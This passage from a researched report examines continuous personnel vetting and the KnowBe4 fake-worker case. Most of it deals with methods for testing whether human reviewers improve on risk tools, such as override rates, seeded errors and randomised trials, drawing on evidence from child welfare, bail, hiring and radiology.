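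ODNI officials told GAO that they used the data to assess progress only on speed. Even correct figures would not have shown whether the checks find the right people, which is the most important question. GAO had reported in 2017 that ODNI had not decided how to measure the performance of continuous checks. GAO later found that ODNI still had not assessed that performance, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. GAO (2026) said in July that ODNI had still not dealt with the unreliable data.

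The reform is also late. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that the council moved its completion date from the end of fiscal year 2026 to the end of fiscal year 2028. Much of the delay comes from a computer system that the Defense Department originally expected to finish in 2019. The department had spent $2.4 billion on that system and the older ones by 2024, and it projects spending another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule.

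Meanwhile, agencies are handling a growing number of alerts with older systems. Czyz reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Part of the increase comes from enrolling more people. Following up on alerts also takes time from other work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) lists this follow-up as one reason DCSA's pending investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter.

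The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor". By June 2026, agencies had enrolled 54 per cent of the staff who hold "non-sensitive public trust" positions, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets. The council had meant to enrol all of them by September 2025. According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), DCSA's director confirmed that not all enrolled staff were actually under continuous vetting. There was a similar gap in Pell's case, where 800 applications never reached her tool.

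At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Contractors' staff must still complete a new questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA (2026). A questionnaire can reveal problems that a person admits, or lies that a record contradicts. It is much less likely to reveal problems that the person hides and nobody has recorded, so the government now depends more on colleagues and managers to report them.

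Ending reinvestigations can still be reasonable. They took investigators' time, and if they found little that record checks would have missed, the government has lost little. ODNI could have checked this by comparing the problems that reinvestigations uncovered with those that record checks had already flagged. That comparison would be useful before another agency or a private employer copies the decision.

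### People under an unresolved alert

An alert can harm someone before anyone decides whether it is right. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reports a complaint from LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the defence contractor MANTECH, that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. Coleman asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve contractors' security officers in resolving alerts. In GAO's survey, an estimated 35 per cent of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations into alerts.

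Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026 and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92 per cent as low risk, 6 per cent as medium and 2 per cent as high. We can't tell from these ratings how many alerts were false alarms, because a low-risk alert may correctly record something minor, such as a late payment.

When so few alerts are high risk, reviewers may start closing them unread. A firm that runs its own record checks should therefore choose records that are relevant to the job. For a cashier, a fraud conviction may justify a review, but a late credit card payment probably doesn't.

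The firm should also tell the employee what the record says and let her correct it before restricting her access, unless the danger is urgent. She can often settle a case of mistaken identity in five minutes, while an investigator who isn't allowed to ask her may take weeks. Setting a deadline for resolving each alert prevents a delay from becoming an unofficial punishment.

### A North Korean worker at KnowBe4

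Re-examination works less well when the first check accepted a false identity. In 2024, KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other firms' staff to recognise scams, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. Stu Sjouwerman, its founder and then chief executive, described the case that July in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*.

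The company held four video interviews and compared the candidate's face with the photograph on his application. Someone had used AI to alter a stock photograph to resemble him. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American.

KnowBe4 sent the new employee's laptop to an address where an accomplice kept such machines running so that workers abroad could control them. On the evening of 15 July, the company's security software detected malware on the laptop. The employee told the security team that he was trying to fix a slow router, then said he couldn't take a call. The team cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the first suspicious activity. Sjouwerman wrote that the man had not gained access to company systems or taken any data.

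The background check had confirmed that a person with that name had a clean record, but not that the man on the video call was that person. Repeating the check every month would have kept returning the other person's clean record. KnowBe4 caught him because it was also monitoring activity on the laptop, and it limited the possible damage by giving new staff little access.

Such schemes were still widespread in 2025. In June, the US Justice Department announced searches in 16 states of 29 suspected "laptop farms", where accomplices keep the machines. It said North Korean workers had got jobs at more than 100 American companies. In July, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme involved 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In December, Amazon's chief security officer said the company had stopped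 more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024.

In February 2026, a US court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supplied stolen identities to such workers, to five years in prison. Employers cannot learn from these prosecutions how many workers are still undetected, because the cases include only those who were caught.

An employer can re-examine remote staff by checking that each person matches the identity that was cleared. It can ask an employee to collect a replacement laptop in person and show an identity document, or to visit an office when they get access to more sensitive systems. Both take a day's travel and may be hard for a disabled employee or a carer, so the firm should offer an equally strong alternative. A video call is not strong enough, since KnowBe4's new hire had passed four.

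### A supplier's certificate

A buyer of services usually can't examine a supplier's staff and systems, so it asks for a certificate. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm's opinion on the supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The supplier largely decides which of its systems the report covers. A buyer who sees "SOC 2" on a website may assume that the whole company has been checked and that the checks are continuing.

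A dispute in 2026 raised a more basic doubt about whether the examination behind such reports had taken place at all. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates. In March, an anonymous author who claimed to have worked for one of its customers published an accusation online. The author said that Delve had given customers evidence of meetings and tests that never happened, and that auditors had approved the results with little scrutiny. If so, Delve's customers, and their customers in turn, were relying on certificates based on little real checking.

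Delve denied the accusations. It said that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the reports, and that it supplied templates like those other compliance companies offer. The accusations came from an anonymous author, not a court or regulator.

Days later, attackers put password-stealing code into two releases of LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models. The company behind LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates through Delve and said it would get new ones through another provider. The attack is confirmed, but it does not prove the accusations against Delve, because a company with properly audited controls can also suffer such an attack. An auditor who examines how staff approve changes does not inspect every release.

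TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and it said that it re-examined every holder each year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, so no court ruled on the charge. The case still shows why a buyer should ask for the date and results of the latest review as well as the seal.

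Pell can learn more from a certificate by reading the report behind it. She needs to know who the auditor was, which systems and dates the report covers, and which controls failed. If her payroll supplier's report covers only its London data centre and the payroll runs in Dublin, the report gives her no evidence about the payroll. She can also ask the auditor in one email whether it issued the report, which gives her evidence that the supplier doesn't control.

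Between reports, she relies on specific events to prompt a new check. Her contract can require the supplier to tell her within a few days about a security breach, a new owner or a new subcontractor, and to let her re-examine it afterwards. A small customer may not get those terms from a large supplier. She can still limit what the supplier can access, for example by sending the payroll company staff names and bank details but not medical records.

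## Testing whether human review changes outcomes

Ruth Pell's re-tests measure how often the screening tool is wrong, but not whether the people who review its results correct the errors. Recruiters could open every file and still hire the same people the tool would have chosen on its own. Organisations often judge review by its override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the tool's output. But this rate counts harmful overrides the same way as corrective ones, which replace a wrong output with a right decision.

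### Override rates

In the running example, the tool makes 530 errors on 10,000 applicants: 490 false alarms and 40 misses. A reviewer who checked every file and made no mistakes would override 5.3 per cent of results. A reviewer who reversed 530 results at random would have the same override rate but would correct about 28 errors and create about 502 new ones.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers override ten results in 10,000, the tool may have made only ten errors, or it may have made 530 while the reviewers read almost nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate. It concludes that someone who never overrides a tool known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair only once the reviewer has read enough cases. A reviewer who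 has read only 50 cleared files has probably seen none that the tool cleared wrongly, so she may have been right to override nothing.

High override rates can also mislead. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a tool recommended either cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and in 30.1 per cent when it was hidden. Most of the apparent overrides may therefore have been ordinary differences of opinion. The researchers also found that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates, because frequent correction does not by itself prove good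 oversight.

An overall override rate also doesn't show which errors the reviewer corrects. If she overturns all 490 false alarms and ignores the cleared files, her rate is 4.9 per cent, close to a perfect reviewer's, but all 40 bad risks among them get through. Pell should report the override rates for flags and clearances separately. A perfect reviewer would overturn 75 per cent of flags and 0.4 per cent of clearances.

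Many organisations send reviewers only the flagged cases, so reviewers cannot correct the cases a tool misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, but it did not test reviewers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found the opposite gap in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* says some hiring managers consider successful candidates properly but reject low scorers with a click. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated.

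### What to record for each case

The ICO said in 2019 that monitoring reports should identify reviewers who routinely agree with the tool and cannot show that they assessed the case, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A reviewer can show this only if the firm keeps suitable records. Here are three files from Pell's firm:

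| | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's view before seeing the output | Flag | Flag | Clear |
| Tool's output | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Final decision | Flag | Clear | Clear |
| Time taken | 14 minutes | 9 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Reason | Former employer has never heard of him | "Low score" | None given |
| Later outcome | Investigator confirmed a forged reference | Firm dismissed her for theft after eight months | No known problem |

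A log of overrides would contain only File A. File B would look like routine agreement, although the reviewer was right until she saw the clearance. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment sometimes made the same mistake. The reviewer of File C probably didn't read it, but the outcome alone wouldn't show that. A short review time is better evidence that a reviewer didn't read a file than a long one is that she did, because a file can stay open while she is on the phone.

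If the reviewer and the tool both give a number, these records also show how far the tool moved her:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer first puts an applicant's risk at 20 per cent, the tool estimates 60, and she settles on 50. Her estimate moved 30 of the 40 points towards the tool's, so the tool's influence is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. An influence of zero means she ignored the tool, and one means she adopted its estimate.

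The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, advises organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. The firm should also record when each outcome came to light, since a clean record shows less about a recent hire, who has had little time to steal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for research done by AI, covering whether and how a person reviewed each output, how severe any defects were, and how long the defects took to surface.

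The record should also show whether the reviewer's decision took effect. If a job offer went out in the morning, a flag that afternoon may change nothing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight", and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes.

### The break-even condition

Review can add errors as well as remove them. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that she overturns a correct one. After review, the errors that remain are the wrong outputs she left alone and the correct ones she spoiled:

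error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than the original error rate, *e*, only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose Pell's reviewer reads every file and corrects 40 per cent of the 530 errors, which is 212. The other 9,470 outputs are correct, and if she overturns more than about 2.2 per cent of them (212 ÷ 9,470), she adds more errors than she removes. Overturning 1 per cent would add 95 errors and reduce the total from 530 to 413, while overturning 3 per cent would add 284 and raise the total to 602.

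The condition gets harder to meet as the tool improves. If the tool made errors in only 1 per cent of cases, the same reviewer would do net harm by overturning more than 0.4 per cent of correct outputs. A firm that buys a better tool should therefore retest its human review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

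### Weighing misses against false alarms

The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that hiring a bad risk costs the firm $10,000, turning away a good applicant costs $500, and the reviewer's decision is final. The table compares a lenient reviewer, who sees only flagged files, with a strict one, who sees only cleared files. The strict reviewer is the checker from the running example, who recognises half the bad risks and wrongly rejects one good applicant in a hundred.

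| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 245 false alarms | 20 misses |
| Errors introduced | 40 bad risks cleared | 93 good applicants rejected |
| Total errors | 205 fewer | 73 more |
| Cost of errors | $277,500 more | $153,500 less |

The lenient reviewer makes the firm's decisions more accurate and much more expensive. The strict reviewer does the reverse, although reading 9,350 files at $20 each costs $187,000. Counting both her time and the good applicants she rejects, her review pays only if a bad hire costs more than $11,675:

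($187,000 + 93 × $500) ÷ 20 = $11,675

People may disagree about these costs, especially when one of them is a person's loss of liberty. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest testing a range of cost ratios. The analyst can then report which ratios favour the human, which favour the tool, and for which the data are inconclusive.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a case with a known wrong output that the firm places in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Pell might take a file in which an investigator once found a forged diploma, change the name, and mark it as cleared. Because Pell knows the right answer, she can tell within days whether the reviewer caught the error, instead of waiting years for a theft.

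Small tests give rough estimates. If the reviewer catches 15 of 50 seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 19 and 44 per cent. At the low end of that range, she could overturn at most about 1.1 per cent of correct outputs without doing net harm, and at the high end about 2.5 per cent. If she catches 60 of 200, the range for her catch rate narrows to between 24 and 37 per cent.

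Pell also has to include files with known correct outputs, because seeded errors alone can't measure how often the reviewer overturns correct ones. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to check about 135 of these files without overturning any before Pell could be confident that the rate is below 2.2 per cent.

Airports use this method more than anyone. Software inserts images of weapons and other prohibited items into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer responds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers over four years. When the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them, an officer's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 images, with 70 per cent of the variation between officers'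 scores reflecting real differences between them.

They recommend at least 80 per cent, and ideally more than 90, if a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they used, reaching those levels would take about 170 and 390 images respectively. Pell should not discipline a recruiter on the results of only 50 seeded files.

A reviewer may catch seeded errors because they look false. In an earlier study at another airport, officers thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. However, Buser and colleagues found that officers' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An employer has less assurance, because it can seed only the kinds of deception it already knows about.

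Seeding too many errors inflates the result, because people find targets more easily when they are more common. About four in 1,000 cleared files are normally bad. If Pell adds 50 seeded errors to 1,000 cleared files, about 5 per cent of the queue is bad, twelve times the usual share. The reviewer will probably catch a larger share of them than she would on a normal day. Spreading the 50 over 5,000 files is more realistic, but takes 100 working days at 50 files a day, and bad files are still three times as common as usual. Airports seed partly to keep officers alert, so their scores may also overstate how well officers would do without seeding.

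### Blind parallel decisions

In this test, one reviewer decides a set of cases with the tool's output and another decides the same cases without it. Pell can use the 2025 applicants from her validation, for whom she knows the right answers. If reviewers who see the tool's clearances catch 10 of the 40 misses, while those who don't see them catch 20, the clearances would appear to be making reviewers worse at spotting misses, as the missing marks did in the mammography study.

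Each group should have several reviewers, so that one unusually good reviewer doesn't distort the comparison. Having the same reviewer decide each case twice avoids that problem, but she may remember the file.

Unless the correct answers are known, the test measures only how often people disagree. Two reviewers and a tool can all accept the same forged diploma. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know they are being tested, or less carefully when they know their decision won't count.

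### Random assignment

A firm can randomly choose the real cases in which the reviewer sees the tool's output. The tool still scores every case, and the firm stores the outputs it hides. If the groups of cases with and without visible output are large enough, a difference in their results must come from showing the output.

This design also partly solves the problem that nobody knows how rejected applicants would have behaved. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. With the output hidden, the firm hires 900, and 15 of them turn out to be bad risks. With the output shown, it hires 880, and 9 of them turn out to be bad risks. Good hires fall from 885 to 871. Both groups should have started with about the same number of good applicants, so showing the output led the firm to reject about 14 more good applicants and hire 6 fewer bad risks. Differences this small could be due to chance, so a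 real test would need far more applicants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning in the bail experiment. Showing the judge the tool's recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. They also compared the judge with the tool alone. The tool never made decisions by itself, so they could only calculate a range for its results. Even so, following the tool alone would have resulted in cash bail for substantially more people who would not have missed court or offended, so the judge was apparently improving on the tool. These were interim results from one county.

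Pell mainly wants to know whether her reviewers improve on the tool, so she could leave a random sample of its outputs unreviewed and compare the results with those her reviewers checked. That may be acceptable for seasonal warehouse workers, but not for people who will control the firm's payments.

People's decisions also change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools had addressed this change. They divide a tool's total effect into the effect of first seeing it and the effect of having grown used to it. If a tool raises accuracy by six percentage points on first use and growing used to it lowers accuracy by eight, reviewers end up two points less accurate than they were without the tool, but a one-day trial would detect only the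 six-point gain.

Randomly choosing the cases in which a reviewer sees the tool's output can give a biased answer, because she gets only half the exposure she would have in ordinary use and carries what she learns from the tool over to the cases where it is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead. Some always see the output, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. With five periods, this design needs at least ten reviewers. A smaller firm can randomly divide its reviewers into those who always see the output and those who never do, but this measures only the total effect.

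### Green and Chen's experiments

Two large online experiments show how much researchers can learn from random assignment. The participants were members of the public, so judges and loan officers may behave differently.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default. They randomly assigned whether participants saw a tool's prediction and how it was presented. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.75.

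| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made their own prediction first | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The tool helped people, but on average their changes made its predictions less accurate. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate they or the tool had been, so asking reviewers whether they add value would be a poor substitute for testing it.

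Among the people who saw the tool, those who made their own prediction first did best. Even their first predictions were better than those of people who never saw the tool, apparently because they had learned from it on earlier cases. A reviewer's recorded first view is therefore not quite what she would have thought if she had never used the tool.

The tool's influence also differed by race. When it gave a higher risk than people's usual estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants but only 0.12 for white defendants. Having people make their own prediction first reduced that gap from 0.38 to 0.07. An average influence score would not have shown this difference, so a firm should compare its records across groups of applicants.

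In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a tool changes how much weight people give to risk. They randomly assigned 2,140 people to either predict risk or make decisions, with or without the tool. No one did both tasks, because estimating risk might itself have made decision-makers more cautious.

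In decisions about government loans for home improvements, the tool lowered participants' average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent and made the estimates more accurate. The lower estimates should have led participants to approve more loans, but the rejection rate did not fall. At an estimated risk of 30 per cent, participants without the tool had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejecting the applicant, while those who saw it had an 18.8 per cent chance. Green and Chen calculate that the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15 per cent if the tool had changed only the estimates.

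In decisions about defendants, the tool made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. They became less likely to detain someone whose risk they put at 30 per cent, and more likely to detain someone at 60 per cent. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw the tool were less supportive of basing decisions on risk, even though risk influenced their own decisions more. The risk estimates and decisions came from different people, so Green and Chen had to infer how risky each decision-maker thought a case was.

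A recruiter could likewise become stricter after seeing risk scores all day, even if the scores are accurate and she overrides none of them. Her firm would reject more people without anyone choosing a stricter policy. To detect this, Pell would need to compare recruiters who see the scores with those who don't.

### Natural glitches

Sometimes a fault makes a tool show reviewers wrong outputs for a while, as happened with a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If the organisation can later calculate the right outputs, it can see how often reviewers followed the wrong ones. The result is more realistic than one from deliberately seeded errors, because the cases are real and the reviewers did not know they were being tested.

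But nobody chose the errors, so they may affect only certain kinds of people or be so odd that anyone would question them. Reviewers who caught most of those might still overlook the tool's ordinary misses, which look like good cases. Pell also can't schedule a glitch, and she would be wrong to leave one running to collect more data.

An organisation can learn from a fault only if it kept the output each reviewer saw. Software that overwrites old scores when someone fixes the fault destroys that evidence. If the Dutch probation service still has OxRec's original estimates, it could compare them with corrected ones and with the advice its staff gave. That would show how often staff had noticed that something was wrong.

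## What studies of professionals reviewing risk tools have found

Professionals who review risk tools have corrected some serious errors, mostly when they had evidence the tool lacked. In other studies, their overrides made decisions worse, or seeing the tool's output did not make them more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from child-welfare agencies, courts and hospitals, and few researchers could test why reviewers did well or badly.

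### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and health services. If the tool rates any child at 18 or above for risk of removal from home, it flags the report. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

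For a time, a fault made some database searches return zero, so the tool scored certain families as if parts of their history did not exist. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers often investigated families whose scores were too low, and so avoided many omission errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those the tool had scored too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the families they investigated despite too low a score were then accepted for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

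Workers were well placed to do so because they heard what the caller said and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. A worker who looked there could see four earlier reports where the tool had counted none.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the fault again in a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They analysed 23,626 reports, 10,946 of them from after the tool's launch, and compared reports that should have had the same score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds that workers investigated a report were about 70 per cent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right.

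The fault probably affected riskier families more, since a low score is very unlikely to have made workers more suspicious. When workers investigated underscored families, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high as for similar families with correct scores. Workers evidently did not follow the score blindly, but the low scores may still have reassured them a little, and they might have investigated even more of these families if the scores had been right.

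The evidence on wrong flags is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that workers investigated 57 per cent of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged reports, which suggests that they overrode wrong flags more readily. However, the later paper includes only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the true rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent.

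Fogliato and colleagues also compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Workers seemed to investigate the flagged reports more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, but neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Both papers could be right, since workers may resist wrong flags more than correct ones and still follow some of the wrong ones.

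The workers took some account of the tool. After its launch, they investigated 77 per cent of the reports that should have been flagged, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the others, down from 61 per cent. The share of investigated families accepted for services rose from 14 to 17 per cent. Acceptance is imperfect evidence of accuracy, because a social worker decides it and the county never observes it for families it did not investigate.

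Workers also produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone. With the tool, they investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent. The gap was also nine percentage points before the county used the tool, so the tool had not narrowed it. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) concluded that the same tool did reduce racial disparities.

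### Child-welfare tools elsewhere

Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in another child-welfare agency, where workers saw scores for a random selection of reports. This design avoids the main weakness of the Allegheny evidence. According to the summary in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), with the tool, the agency chose more accurately where to intervene, hospitals reported fewer injuries to children, and racial and economic disparities fell.

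Hospital injuries are a better measure than acceptance for services, since they don't depend on the agency's opinion of the family. The trial is therefore the best evidence that a tool can help child-welfare workers. But it compared workers with the tool to workers without it, so we can't tell from the fall in injuries whether the workers' overrides improved on the tool.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a tool in December 2021. Teams of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports, which leaves about 15 minutes for each. Because of a technical limit, the facilitator could display the tool's score only in morning meetings, so the researchers compared morning with afternoon decisions. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report.

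The effects were small and faded after the first months. Morning teams became less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and of the cases they did take up, they sent more to a less intrusive form of assessment. There was no such effect on higher-risk reports.

The comparison is shaky, though. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk score was 11 in both. The researchers lacked precise records of which earlier reports had gone to morning teams, so they could not properly check whether the gap existed before the launch. Their tables also conflict, with one showing children whose teams used the tool as about three percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years and another showing them as five points more likely. Vaithianathan also has a professional interest in such tools, having helped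 develop Allegheny County's.

Even so, the fading effect may be a real-life example of the problem Wang and Baiocchi raised, that a short trial can miss changes in how people use a tool.

By design, this county's tool uses 460 items of data on the family's history, and not the report that prompted the call, to predict whether the county will remove the child within two years. Haim and Vaithianathan calculate that the scores predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But the teams' task was to judge whether the reported facts met the legal standard for an investigation, not to predict removals. They would be right to investigate a credible report of a beaten child in a family with no history, even though the tool would give that family a low score.

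### Bail judges

Judges have more freedom than call workers to ignore a tool. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring them to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their earlier habits. The law covered the whole state at once, so other changes in those years may explain part of these results.

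The judges' return to old habits may have been reasonable. A judge who releases several defendants the tool rated low-risk and sees them miss court has some reason to trust it less. But she never learns how the people she jailed would have behaved if released, so she can easily learn from experience to be stricter but will rarely learn to be more lenient.

A tool's recommendation can also influence a judge's decision separately from the risk score behind it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame if a defendant they released committed a violent crime, because they could point out that the tool had recommended release. If so,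 some judges followed the recommendation for that protection, whether or not they thought the tool was accurate.

Fogliato and colleagues report that Albright (2019) found Kentucky judges overrode the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in jailing after the reform.

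Maryland officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, which provided a test similar to Allegheny County's fault. Bushway and colleagues (2012) found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly too high. Because people, rather than software, made these errors, the judges were probably responding to official advice in general.

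*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested overrides most directly, by comparing bail judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations with what the algorithm would have done. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative events.

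Overrides that are "no better than random" can have very different success rates. A reviewer at Ruth Pell's firm who randomly approved flagged applicants would be right 75 per cent of the time, because three in four flags are false alarms, while one who randomly rejected applicants the tool had cleared would be right 0.4 per cent of the time. Pell therefore has to compare each kind of override with the success rate expected by chance before she credits a reviewer for it.

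The finding also depends on how Angelova and colleagues judged bail decisions, which was by defendants' later misconduct. A judge who keeps someone in jail to protect a witness may have a sound reason that this measure doesn't capture. But such reasons would have to be very common to explain why nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm.

In the Dane County experiment, by contrast, the judge apparently improved on a tool that was too quick to recommend cash bail. Whether overrides help depends partly on how good the tool is, and a result from one court may not apply to another.

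### Hiring and lending

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied real hiring decisions at fifteen firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who did so more often made worse hires on average, judged mainly by how long people stayed. Managers had met the applicants, but the errors they introduced apparently outweighed what they learned. How long someone stays is only one sign of a good hire, and it would be a poor measure of whether a firm had screened out thieves.

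*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, describes an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their review did not prevent the discrimination.

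Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar result that year, in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

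Reviewers in both experiments had a difficult task, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions. A single recommendation of one qualified applicant over another can look reasonable. A recruiter could agree with 20 such choices in a row without noticing that the tool had preferred the same group each time, although an analyst with all the results could find the pattern in an afternoon.

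### Doctors with AI predictions

Radiologists can have information that an AI system lacks, such as the patient's symptoms and blood tests. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information helps. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added.

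The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 per cent.

The average effect of the AI predictions combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better when they would have been unsure without it, and worse when they would have been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

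Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the second mistake does harm. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a certain shadow is four times as common in patients who have it. The rule for combining evidence is:

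new odds = old odds × how many times as common the evidence is in people with the condition

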